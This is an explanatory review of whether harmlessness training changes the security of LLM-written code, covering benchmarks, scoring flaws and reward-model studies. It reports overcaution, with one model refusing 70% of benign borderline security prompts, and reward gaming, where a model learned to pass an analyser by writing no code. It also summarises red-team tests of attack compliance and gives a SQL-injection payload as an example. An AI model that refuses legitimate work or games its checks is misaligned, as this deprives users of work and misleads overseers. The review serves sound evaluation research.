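# Does harmlessness training change the security of code that language models write?

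## Harmlessness training, insecure code and how each is measured

Programmers now give much of their routine coding to large language models, usually chat models, which answer requests written in ordinary language. Before release, developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware. The same model will write most of the code an honest user asks for, and some of that code has security holes. Does training a model to refuse harmful requests also change how secure its ordinary code is? A related question is whether models that are better at coding write more secure code.

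Both questions are hard to settle with a benchmark because the word "safe" covers two different behaviours and some common scoring methods give a model credit for code it never wrote.

### How developers make a chat model

A chat model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next fragment of a huge body of text and code from what came before. According to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), most of the code comes from public, open-source repositories, many of them on GitHub. One such collection, The Stack, holds source files in 358 programming languages. The people who wrote this code made mistakes, and the repositories largely do not enforce secure practices or remove files with known vulnerabilities. A model that learns to imitate the code can therefore learn the mistakes too.

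Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. It will write a plausible second half for a half-written function, but it may follow a question with three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Developers then train the base model on requests paired with good answers. This step, instruction tuning, makes the model follow instructions.

In preference training, which comes next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those marks, and an algorithm then adjusts the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Newer methods often skip the second model and train on the marked pairs directly. Developers usually collect marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness,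 the better answer is the one that completes the task. For harmlessness, the prompts are requests for something dangerous, and the better answer is a refusal or leaves out the dangerous part.

Harmlessness training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or soften its answers to them. Some developers also put refusals in the instruction-tuning data, so the stages overlap in practice. In most of the literature, an "aligned" model is one that has been through all of these stages.

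### Two behaviours under one word

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts and complained that writers on "code security" routinely conflate two kinds of test. Refusal tests address deliberate misuse by checking whether a model complies with openly malicious requests. Vulnerability tests give the model routine programming tasks and check the resulting code for exploitable bugs that an honest user could introduce by accident.

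Attack compliance is how often a model helps when someone openly asks for assistance with a cyberattack. The insecure-code rate is the share of answers to ordinary coding requests that contain a security weakness. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. For example, it can refuse every malware request and still write an insecure login page for an online shop.

CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, measures whether a model refuses malicious requests separately from whether it writes insecure code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, pointed out that code on its own is often neither malicious nor benign. A script that encrypts a home directory can protect privacy or serve as ransomware, so their refusal test relies on the user's stated intent. A weakness in code is present whatever the user intended. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025),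 in *PurpCode*, make the same distinction in training. They describe traditional safety training as concentrating on rejecting malicious prompts, and treat secure coding as something to teach in addition.

A database lookup shows what a weakness looks like. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds a customer's orders by name. A model might join strings to build the query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
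cursor.execute(query)
```

This works for almost every customer (O'Brien would break it by accident). But somebody can type `x' OR '1'='1` into the name field. The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is always true, the query returns everybody's orders. The safe version is a parameterised query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
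```

Here the command and the name reach the database separately. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

Security researchers call this flaw SQL injection. It is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of types of software weakness, which the non-profit MITRE maintains. Liu and colleagues counted 943 entries in the list. Ji and colleagues note that it names weaknesses, which can become vulnerabilities once an attacker finds and exploits them. SQL injection is one of the oldest flaws in the textbooks, and models still produce it. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) put it in a group of classic bugs on which models wrote secure code 60–80% of the time.

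### Three ways to score the code

The method that takes the least work is a static analyser, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit are common choices, and CyberSecEval includes its own detector. An analyser gives the same result every time and can check tens of thousands of programs. It is good at finding dangerous code, such as the string-built query above, but much worse at finding missing safeguards. If a page never checks whether the visitor is allowed to see it, there may be no insecure line to match.

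How much this matters depends on the code, and the published figures are not encouraging. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, ran analysers on programs that worked and had also gone through security tests. The analysers reported a relevant weakness in 15% of the programs that failed the security tests and in 12% of those that passed. On that evidence a warning says little about whether a program is secure. (Most of the tasks came from a single Python collection, so the figures may look better for other languages.)

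Analysers also give different results for the same code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, used three analysers to score GPT-4o's answers to one set of tasks. CodeQL passed 99% of the answers, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%, so the measured insecure-code rate ranges from 1% to 36% depending on the tool. Dai and colleagues then checked a small sample by hand. Of the 21 flawed and 21 clean programs in their published table, CodeQL missed 19 of the flawed ones.

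Such errors may not cancel out when a researcher compares two models with the same tool. For some models in the same study, Bearer rated the code as less secure after a hardening method, while Bandit rated it as more secure. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which relies on CodeQL, treats the score as a proxy for security and not as a guarantee. It seems right to treat any analyser's score this way.

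The next method is to have a judge review the code. A human expert can follow a program's logic and notice a missing check, but experts are slow, so hand-checked samples usually contain only dozens or hundreds of programs. Many researchers therefore use another language model as the judge. In Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, two model judges caught nearly every real flaw, but one also wrongly flagged 18 of the 21 clean programs, and the other flagged all 21. In one case, the judge reported that sensitive data was leaking through logging in code that did no logging.

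Rahman and colleagues compared a much newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with static analysers at the same false-alarm rate of 12%. It caught 21% of the insecure but working programs in their sample, and the analysers caught 18%. It did far better at locating flaws in programs already known to be insecure. Its first choice was the vulnerable statement 70% of the time, although this test covered only flaws that analysers could also locate.

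Judges can also approve code that attempts the right defence but implements it badly. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used a panel of models to judge whether programs followed the relevant secure-coding principle, then compared the verdicts with the results of actual attacks. The panel passed one program that was supposed to validate a value before putting it into a web response header. The program checked that the text was legal UTF-8, but line-break characters are legal UTF-8, so an attack that used them succeeded.

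The most direct method is an exploit test, which runs the program and attacks it. For the orders function, a test would submit `x' OR '1'='1` and check whether other people's orders come back. A successful attack proves that the code is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack didn't work. Someone also has to write every attack in advance. CWEval and BaxBench, two benchmarks of this type, cover 31 and 13 of the 943 CWE types.

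Exploit tests also have subtler problems. *DualGauge* (2025) describes two programs given a malicious file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but the secure one rejects the path, while the vulnerable one opens the forbidden file and then fails for another reason. A test that checks only the output cannot distinguish them. Other tests are too strict and fail programs for breaking rules the prompt never mentioned. Rahman and colleagues found this in 98% of their tasks on CWE-770, a weakness in which a program sets no limit on the resources it uses.

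### Code that does not work

All three methods can rate a broken program as secure. Dai and colleagues collected an answer that contains only some imports and the first line of a function. It would pass any security check because code that does nothing has no weakness.

Measuring security with a single analyser and no functional tests can distort results. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-examined PromSec, a method for making generated code safer. CodeQL rated 98.5% of its output secure, but the figure fell to 15.5% when the code had to satisfy several analysers and pass functional tests.

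The remedy is to run functional tests and security checks on the same program. The functional-and-secure rate is the share of tasks on which the code both works and passes the security tests. When the model gets one attempt per task, it breaks down as follows:

functional-and-secure rate = share of tasks with working code × share of working code that is secure

The share of tasks with working code and the share of that code that is secure can move in opposite directions. Patir and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to criticise and rewrite its own answers. The secure share of its working code rose from 59.8% to 75.9%, but the share of tasks with working code fell from 68.9% to 48.7%. As a result, the share of tasks with code that was both working and secure fell from 41.2% to 37.0%. In one task, the model removed a command-injection vulnerability by listing the directory without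 the shell command `ls -l`, but the new code failed the functional test because it no longer behaved as the task required.

### What refusals do to the score

A refusal is the extreme case of code that does nothing, and it matters most here because harmlessness training teaches models to refuse. In a hypothetical example, model A answers 100 ordinary coding prompts. An analyser flags 30 of the answers, and 50 are functional and secure. Model B writes the same code as A but refuses 20 of the prompts at random. The analyser flags 24 of its 80 answers, and 40 are functional and secure.

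| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged answers | 30 | 24 |
| Pass rate if refusals count as clean | 70% | 76% |
| Insecure-code rate among answered prompts | 30% | 30% |
| Functional-and-secure rate, all prompts | 50% | 40% |

B's code is no safer, and B gives its users less of it, even though its pass rate makes it look safer by six points.

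Whether a published score has this flaw depends on its denominator, which papers do not always state. Bhatt and colleagues define their pass rate as the share of all test cases without a detected insecure practice. Taken literally, that definition would count a refusal as a pass.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for code that an analyser passed, the model learned that it could always pass by writing no code. They then gave the full reward only to answers containing secure code, 0.8 to refusals without code, and nothing to vulnerable code.

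Leaving refusals out of the denominator fixes the example above, but only because B refused at random. A real model is more likely to refuse prompts that mention passwords, shell commands or network scans, which may also be the ones that tend to produce weak code. Suppose 12 of B's 20 refusals fell on prompts where A's answer was flagged. B would then have 18 flagged answers out of 80, an insecure-code rate of 22.5% against A's 30%, even though both models wrote the same code for every prompt B answered. The choice of prompts can matter a great deal. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained only 6%. The fairest comparison uses the prompts that both models answered.

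The functional-and-secure rate does not have this loophole, since a refusal counts as a failure. But the rate alone does not explain why B scored 40 rather than 50. The difference could come from refusals, broken programs or working programs with vulnerabilities, and only the last would mean that harmlessness training had made the code less secure. A comparison of aligned and unaligned models therefore has to report refusals, the insecure-code rate among answered prompts and the functional-and-secure rate separately.

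## Why harmlessness training might or might not affect code security

Preference training moves a model towards high-scoring answers. If the scores are unrelated to vulnerabilities, there is no obvious reason for the code to become more or less secure. A short derivation shows that the effect depends on how often the model wrote secure code before training and how much better or worse secure code scores than insecure code.

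### The odds of a secure answer

In the standard version of preference training, developers look for a model π that maximises this quantity:

```
average reward − β × divergence from the starting model
```

The reward r(x,y) is the score for answer y to prompt x. It usually comes from a reward model, which learns to predict raters' marks. The divergence penalty measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. Without it, training tends to push a model towards odd text that happens to score well. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so the reward dominates when β is small.

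For a single prompt, the problem has an exact solution. As a sum over all possible answers, the quantity is:

```
Σ π(y|x) × [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]
```

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This is only possible if the part in square brackets is the same for every answer. Solving for π then gives the best possible model, π*:

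```
π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / β )
```

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For two answers to the same prompt, one secure and one insecure, the constant of proportionality cancels:

```
new odds = starting odds × exp( (r_secure − r_insecure) / β )
```

Suppose the starting model writes the secure version 70% of the time and the insecure version 30%, and β is 0.1. If both versions get the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the secure share stays at 70%. If the secure version gets 0.1 more reward, its odds rise from 2.33 to 6.34 and its share rises to about 86%. But raters may prefer the insecure version because it is simpler. If the insecure version gets 0.05 more reward, the secure share falls to about 59%.

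The formula also covers refusals. Suppose the starting model refuses a prompt 1% of the time and splits its other answers 70:30 between secure and insecure code. If the reward for refusing is now 0.3 higher than the reward for either version of the code, refusals rise to about 17%. Secure answers then make up 58% of the total and insecure ones 25%, which is still a 70:30 split. On any one prompt, then, extra refusals don't change the security of the code the model still writes.

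Harmlessness is also only part of the reward. If the reward is the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, the exponential is a product of two factors, one for each score. Testing a model before and after all its preference training measures their combined effect. The code could become less secure because helpfulness raters liked short programs, even if the harmlessness scores made no difference.

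The formula describes an idealised end point for one prompt. Real training stops earlier and uses one set of weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can alter many others. The prompts in harmlessness training are mostly requests for something dangerous, so training may never score an answer to "write a login page". In that case, neither the reward nor the penalty acts on that answer directly, and any change to it comes from generalisation, which the formula does not describe.

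### What base models start with

In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues tried to measure whether base models assign higher probability to vulnerable code or to secure code. They collected 2,516 pairs of code passages from GitHub, covering 25 CWE types. Each pair shows the same passage before and after a programmer fixed a known vulnerability. They then computed the probability of each version under six open base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

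Their main result is that the models favour insecure code in about 92% of cases. This figure includes every pair in which the vulnerable version scores higher than the secure one on at least one of three measures: total probability, average probability per token (a token is a short fragment of text), or the model's certainty about the next token. The vulnerable version has the higher total probability in about 84% of pairs, but the secure version has the higher average probability per token in about 75%.

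Length probably explains much of this contradiction. A passage's total probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so extra tokens nearly always lower it. The fixes were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer than the vulnerable versions, depending on how the model splits text. If each token has a probability of about one in five, 71 extra tokens lower the total by a factor of about 5^71.

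Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result, because the difference in length barely correlates with which version wins (r = −0.078 for one model). This seems a weak test, because once the fix is long enough to lose, adding another hundred tokens does not change the outcome. They also concede that length may confound their measure of security. The per-token average has a different problem, because longer passages tend to repeat names and patterns, which makes their later tokens easier to predict.

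One of their examples, from the Python numerical library NumPy, avoids the issue because both versions contain the same lines. The vulnerable version handles a subarray before it checks the number of dimensions, and the fix moves the check to the front. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gives the vulnerable order about 135 times the probability of the safe one. A single pair proves little, but a large set of equal-length pairs would be much more informative than the 92% figure.

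The breakdown by type of weakness is not reliable either. According to the paper's text, the models do relatively well on injection flaws, including SQL injection, but in its results for CodeLlama-13B, SQL injection is among the five types with the weakest preference for secure code.

These probabilities also don't directly measure the starting odds in the formula. Melo and colleagues scored fragments of existing files, without any user request. Preference training normally starts from an instruction-tuned model, whose odds may differ from those of its base model. A more direct method is to ask a model for code many times and count the secure answers.

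In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested four instruction-tuned models and found that they wrote secure code about 60% of the time. They say such models frequently write insecure code, "just like their pretrained versions". If the models nearly always favoured the flaw, however, the rate of secure code would be much lower. But the models are old, and the score comes from CodeQL, the analyser that missed most of the flawed programs in Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample.

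### Whether raters prefer secure code

The other term is the reward gap, which depends first on how people or models judge the answers. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built CodePrefBench to test such judgements. For its security part, they had GPT-4o repair Python programs that analysers had flagged in CyberSecEval, then ran the analysers again to confirm each repair. This gave 207 pairs, each with a vulnerable program and a secure one.

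Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair. Nearly all of the team had more than two years of programming experience, and each security or efficiency judgement took about nine minutes on average. The majority vote scored only 59.7% on security, where 50% is chance, because the developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure and a tie counts as half a point. These figures imply that the vote was right about 87% of the time when it favoured one version, which it did in only about a quarter of the pairs. The developers nevertheless rated their confidence in the security judgements as high or very high.

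A rater who only has to say which answer is more helpful would presumably notice fewer security differences than someone looking for them, so a reward gap close to zero is plausible for many coding prompts.

Even a small lean could matter, though. Reward models usually learn from the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns a reward gap into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

```
P(rater prefers secure) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r_secure − r_insecure) ) )
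```

On this scale, the gap of 0.1 in the earlier example means that raters choose the secure version just 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal optimum would still raise the share of secure code from 70% to 86%. If raters chose the secure version 60% of the time, the share would rise to about 99%. Chat models write secure code far less often than that. Either real training stops far short of this optimum, or the reward on ordinary coding prompts mostly doesn't reflect the raters' preference.

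Some raters may instead favour code with fewer safeguards. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer concise code with fewer independent paths through it. An input check adds a path, so a rater with this preference would mark down a safeguard that models tend to leave out. The effect should depend on the weakness. The parameterised query that prevents SQL injection is no more complicated than the unsafe version, but a proper permission check can add several lines.

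### Whether reward models prefer secure code

Language models can do much better than the developers on CodePrefBench when prompted to judge security. Mistral Large 2 chose the secure version in 99.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98.1%. The pairs are fairly easy, since an analyser can tell the two versions apart.

Asking a judge model to consider security makes a large difference to how consistently it favours secure code. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained smaller models as judges, using pairs of code before and after an improvement. When they removed the security criterion from the prompt, one judge's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%. Both still favoured secure code. The prompt without the criterion is probably closer to ordinary preference training, in which nobody mentions vulnerabilities.

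*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) ran a broader test on dozens of existing reward models. Its security part has nearly 1,000 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages, mostly from GitHub changes that fixed a vulnerability. Most of the general-purpose models that output a single number scored the secure version higher in 62–78% of pairs, and a few were close to 50%. The strongest of these models reached 86–89% on pairs that tested whether code works.

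Paul and colleagues call current reward models largely unusable for judging qualities such as security. That may be fair if the aim is to certify code, but a reward model that chooses the secure version in 70% of pairs tends to prefer secure code, and preference training could amplify that tendency. However, the test doesn't measure how far apart the two versions score, and a reward model can order most pairs correctly with differences too small to have much effect.

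It is also unclear how much of the lean towards secure code is due to security itself. In the pairs from GitHub, the secure program is always the newer version of the file, and the update may have improved other things too. A reward model that Paul and colleagues trained only on pairs of correct and faulty code still chose the secure version in 76% of the security pairs. Their explanation for this kind of transfer is that other improvements often come with functional changes. If so, training for helpfulness could make code somewhat more secure by favouring programs that work.

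Several reward models that output their scores as text scored the secure version higher in only 15–30% of pairs. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scale of such scores. The results probably fell so far below 50% because many pairs tied and ties counted as errors. A tie is a reward gap of zero, which leaves the odds unchanged under the formula.

Reward models do considerably better when their training data includes security pairs. Paul and colleagues' own reward models, trained this way, reached 88–95%. *SecCodePRM* (2026) similarly found that a general-purpose reward model choosing the best of ten candidate answers picked secure code less often than one trained for security. The ten candidates usually included a secure answer, so most of the remaining failures came from ranking an insecure answer above it.

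These results suggest that a small positive reward gap is more likely than a negative one, at least for flaws visible in the code. But nearly all of them concern code quality or general preference, so they are weak evidence about the harmlessness part of the reward, which is the part in question.

### Rival predictions

Harmlessness training could still affect ordinary code through generalisation. The arguments about how are conjectures, but they predict different results.

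Harmlessness training might make code more secure by teaching the model a general notion of harm. Training teaches it not to help people steal data, and the same notion might make it less likely to write a web page that leaks data. Models can recognise many flaws that they nevertheless write, so there is some room for this improvement. Work on emergent misalignment found a link in the reverse direction. After fine-tuning on insecure code, some models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

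Harmlessness training might not affect code security, because a model can do well in it by recognising malicious requests, without learning anything more general. An ordinary request for a login page contains no sign of malice. Paul and colleagues also separate harmlessness from code security in the instructions they give their reward models. They list hate speech, violence and self-harm under harmlessness, and put input validation and other secure practices under a separate heading.

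One of their experiments comes close to testing this idea in a reward model. Before training on code, their models train on about 110,000 general preference pairs, which cover relevance, helpfulness and harmlessness. Without this stage, an otherwise identical model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.0% on security pairs and from 89.4% to 86.4% on correctness. The general stage therefore helped a little, but it helped correctness more, so there is no sign that it taught anything specific to security. This is a weak test of harmlessness training, because the stage mixed several kinds of preference and both models later trained on security pairs.

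A more pessimistic argument is that any training on text other than code can weaken coding habits. The penalty in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point only on the prompts used in training. If those prompts are conversations about weapons and self-harm, nothing directly protects the habit of checking a file path. Other kinds of training could have the same effect, and researchers have looked for a similar one by fine-tuning models on online comments. Weakening coding habits would not necessarily make the code less secure, because some of those habits are bad. Bhatt and colleagues conjecture that skilled models write insecure code because they imitate public code so well.

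Finally, the model might learn to add warnings without changing the code. If asked for the orders function, the model could still join the strings and then advise the user to validate the name before using the code in production. A rater who reads the explanation more carefully than the code would reward this. An analyser would find the same flaw as before, but a model judge might be more lenient.

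Some evidence suggests that text around the code affects judges. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues normally removed comments from programs because a plausible comment can make faulty code seem correct. When they left comments in during both training and testing, the weaker of two judges' security score fell from 91.8% to 79.2%, while the stronger judge's score barely changed.

The table lists the results expected under each argument for prompts that the model answers. It also includes the case in which helpfulness raters favour simple code.

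| Argument | Code that works | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes only refusals | No change | No change |
| A general notion of harm spreads to code | Little change | Rises |
| Coding habits wear away | Falls | Could fall or rise, depending on which habits go |
| The model adds warnings | No change | No change, but more caveats in the text |
| Raters reward simple code | Little change | Falls where the secure version is longer |

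Several of these effects could occur together and partly cancel out, so an unchanged rate of insecure code would not prove that training had changed only refusals. Testing models whose refusals have been removed offers another check. If a general notion of harm makes code more secure, and removing refusals also weakens that notion, the code should become less secure again. But removing refusals can also damage coding ability, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

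## CyberSecEval and the finding that better coders wrote less secure code

In December 2023, researchers at Meta tested models with the first version of the CyberSecEval benchmark and reported that those with more coding skill were more likely to write insecure code. Young and Moody still gave this as the study's main observation when they reviewed the benchmark in 2026. If it held generally, models would write more vulnerabilities as they got better at coding, and anyone comparing the security of code from a cautious chat model and a specialised coding model would have to account for their difference in skill.

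The evidence came from only seven models, and the measure of coding skill gave the highest marks for copying insecure code.

### From open-source flaws to test questions

Bhatt and colleagues first built a detector, a set of 189 rules that search code for 50 CWE types. The rules cover eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. Some run on Semgrep, some on weggli, a similar tool for C and C++, and the rest are regular expressions, which match patterns in text. The detector can check incomplete programs, which is useful because models often return fragments.

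Bhatt and colleagues also ran the detector over a large collection of open-source code and turned the insecure lines it found into two sets of tests. In a completion test, the model gets the ten lines before the insecure line and must write what comes next. In an instruction test, the model gets a request in ordinary language, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C". Another language model writes this request by describing the original code, including the insecure line.

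The same detector then grades the answers. An answer passes if no rule matches it.

This design takes its questions from places where programmers actually made mistakes, so nobody has to write them by hand. Earlier benchmarks used handwritten prompts and covered fewer languages. But because every question comes from code that the detector flagged, the original programmers would score zero on this test. The prompts are also more likely than everyday requests to produce insecure code, so a model's failure rate is weak evidence of how often its users receive vulnerable code.

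### Results for seven models

The seven models came from three families. Llama 2 was Meta's general-purpose model, and Code Llama was Llama 2 with further training on code. The others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which Bhatt and colleagues call the most capable coding model they tested, passed 75% of them.

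These rates are probably too low, because the detector misses some flaws. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers in each language by hand to check it. Its precision was 96%, which means that 96% of the answers it flagged were insecure. Its recall was 79%, which means that it caught 79% of the insecure answers. Together, the two figures give an estimate of the true rate:

```
true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall
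```

For every 100 answers from CodeLlama-34b-instruct, the detector flagged 25, and about 24 of those were insecure. If those 24 are 79% of all the insecure answers, the total is 24 / 0.79, or about 30. The same correction raises the seven-model average from 30% to about 36%.

The correction multiplies every model's rate by about 1.2, so it leaves their order unchanged. This assumes the detector works equally well on every model's code, but Bhatt and colleagues report its accuracy by programming language, not by model. Suppose two models both write insecure code 30% of the time, but the detector catches 85% of one model's flaws and 70% of the other's. At 96% precision, it would flag 27% of the first model's answers and 22% of the second's.

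Such a difference is plausible because the rules describe mistakes as human programmers usually make them. A model that imitates human code closely will tend to make the same mistakes in the same form, while a weaker model may write something just as dangerous that no rule matches. This may also help explain why the detector's recall was so much better than CodeQL's in Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, since a model that repeats the original insecure line repeats something the detector has already found.

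The two main results are also hard to reconcile with the finding that better coders wrote less secure code. If the average failure rate was 30% and CodeLlama-34b-instruct, the most capable coder, failed 25% of the time, then it did better than the other six models, which failed about 31% of the time on average. Perhaps the 75% figure refers to only one set of tests, but Bhatt and colleagues do not say so.

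### Similarity as a measure of quality

Bhatt and colleagues measured the quality of the code with BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, and did not run the code to see whether it worked. BLEU counts how many short sequences of words or symbols a text shares with a reference, which here was the original open-source code. Models with higher BLEU scores generally passed fewer security tests, and the claim about better coders is based on this result.

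The trouble is that the reference always contains the insecure practice. Suppose the original program, in C, continues with this line:

```c
strcpy(name, input);
```

The function `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits. If the input is longer than the space set aside for `name`, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Suppose also that the detector flags any use of `strcpy`. Three possible answers would score as follows:

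| Answer | Similarity to the original | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| `strcpy(name, input);` | Identical | Fails |
| `snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);` | About half the symbols match | Passes |
| `return 0;` | Almost nothing matches | Passes |

A careful C programmer would probably prefer the `snprintf` version, which limits the copy to the available space, but the vulnerable line gets the top BLEU score. A model that reproduced every original would get the highest possible quality score and fail every security test, while a model that wrote nothing or refused would get the lowest quality score and pass every test. Among models that imitate the originals to different degrees, this scoring alone tends to produce a negative relationship between quality and security.

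Bhatt and colleagues also found that the models tended to write less secure code in the programming languages they were better at. This doesn't answer the objection, because it relies on the same measure of competence. In a language where a model reproduces the original code more accurately, it will also reproduce the flaw more often.

Memorisation could strengthen the effect. The questions come from public code, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of it in training. A model that remembers a file can complete it with the original insecure line. Larger models generally memorise more, so they could do worse on these tests even if the new code they write is no less secure.

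The instruction tests may have a further problem, because the model that wrote the requests had access to the insecure line. For example, CWE-328 covers the use of weak hash functions such as MD5, which are a poor choice for protecting passwords or detecting tampering. If a request specifies an MD5 hash, a model can pass only by disobeying the request, so models that follow instructions well would do worse. It is unclear how many requests have this defect, but weak hashes are the target of 55 of the 321 Python tasks that a later study took from the benchmark.

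Models that imitated this code more closely did repeat its flaws more often, which fits the conjecture about imitation that Bhatt and colleagues drew from this result. But BLEU does not show whether models that are better at writing working programs also write less secure code.

Seven models are also a small sample, and they are not independent, because models in one family share much of their training data and many design choices. The trend could therefore reflect differences between the three families. Users reach the OpenAI models through a company's service, which may apply its own filters and so affect the results.

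### Llama 2, Code Llama and attack compliance

The comparison between Llama 2 and Code Llama seems to bear directly on harmlessness training. Both descend from the same base models, and Meta's 2023 results suggest that Code Llama did worse on both measures. It was more willing to help attackers, and it belonged to the group of stronger coders that, according to the headline finding, wrote more insecure code. Weaker harmlessness training may explain both results, but this comparison doesn't establish that it does.

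The attack test used 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Security professionals wrote short descriptions of attacks and fragments such as "As a security tester". Bhatt and colleagues combined these and had a Llama 2 chat model rewrite them to add variety. Each tested model answered every prompt three times. A pattern matcher picked out the refusals, and two language models judged whether each remaining answer would help an attacker.

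The models complied with an average of 52% of the requests according to the results section, or 53% according to the introduction and conclusion. In a hand check of 465 answers, the method had 94% precision and 84% recall, so the same correction as before gives a true rate of about 58%. Young and Moody point out that the study reports no measure of agreement between human raters, which makes the hand check harder to assess.

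Models complied least often with requests to hide an intruder's presence or run an attacker's code on someone else's machine. They complied more often with requests to scan or survey a network, which honest administrators also make. Models may comply with these more ambiguous requests because the user could have a legitimate purpose.

Bhatt and colleagues offer two explanations for Code Llama's higher compliance. The first is greater ability, because an answer counts as compliance only if it would be useful to an attacker. A model that agrees to help but writes a useless script counts as harmless. The second is a guess, which they did not test, that the Code Llama models received "less safety conditioning".

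According to Meta's paper on Code Llama, *Open Foundation Models for Code* (2023), the Instruct versions received further training on a mixture of examples meant to make them both safer and more helpful, as well as on machine-generated coding problems with solutions. This combination greatly improved their results on tests of toxic and biased text but made them moderately worse at coding.

A Code Llama Instruct model differs from a Llama 2 chat model in at least three ways: it had more training on code, different examples to teach it to follow instructions, and less safety training. More training on code could make it better at repeating common mistakes. Its instruction training could make it more likely to write a complete program, which gives the detector more to find. Any of the three differences could make Code Llama fail more security tests, so the comparison cannot distinguish between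 them.

An experiment could isolate the effect of safety examples by training two copies of Code Llama on the same code and instructions, and including the safety examples for only one copy. The 2023 study did not make this comparison.

The next version of the benchmark casts some doubt on the idea that coding ability explains attack compliance. For *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack tests in March and April 2024 on Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Average compliance was 28%, down from 52%. The two versions tested different sets of models, so the drop does not show that any particular model had improved, but Bhatt and colleagues reasonably take the many direct refusals as a sign that developers had started to train models to refuse such requests.

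Code Llama models still complied with attack requests more often than Llama 3 models, except for the new CodeLlama-70b-Instruct, which rejected them about as reliably as the other leading models. Its later training more likely explains the difference, because if coding ability alone drove compliance, the largest Code Llama should have been among the most compliant models.

Bhatt and colleagues also tested models with "borderline" prompts, which concern security and may look malicious but have no harmful purpose. CodeLlama-70b-Instruct refused 70% of them, while several other models refused fewer than 15%.

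CyberSecEval 2 reported no new results for insecure code, so it doesn't show whether a model with such a strong tendency to refuse also wrote more secure code on ordinary requests. The tests had not changed, and Bhatt and colleagues referred readers to the 2023 paper.

### Larger models and harmful programming requests

In a larger survey of harmful requests, *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) found a different relationship between model size and compliance. They gave 70 models 509 handwritten prompts about malware, copyright infringement, and other unfair or dangerous uses of software, then sorted the answers into four groups: refusals, harmless information, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one. Three people labelled 1,000 answers with very high agreement, and a classifier trained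 on those labels sorted the rest.

Among models of known size, larger ones were somewhat less likely to give harmful answers without a warning (correlation −0.27) and somewhat more likely to refuse (0.21). Size accounted for only about 7% of the variation in these harmful answers. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that size may not be the cause, since organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety work.

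The three models built specifically for coding came 20th, 49th and 62nd in a ranking from the fewest to the most harmful answers without a warning. This does not support the idea that specialising in code makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, but three models are too few to rule it out.

These results do not directly contradict Meta's, because model size is not the same as coding skill and the two studies count compliance differently. CyberSecEval measures whether an answer would help an attacker. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measure willingness, so malware that does not run counts the same as malware that does. They also discarded prompts with an obvious legitimate use, while CyberSecEval includes many such prompts. A skilled model could plausibly refuse more often and still give more useful help when it agrees.

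Later training had a clearer influence. Several developers had trained existing models further on examples without refusals or moral objections, and these versions were usually more harmful than the originals. But the method did not always work. One such model, built on Llama 3 70B, gave the eighth-fewest harmful answers without a warning among the 70 models. Researchers who use such models to study the effects of removing refusals need to check first that the refusals are gone.

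Nothing in the survey measures the security of ordinary code. It does suggest that harmlessness training can change attack compliance independently of size.

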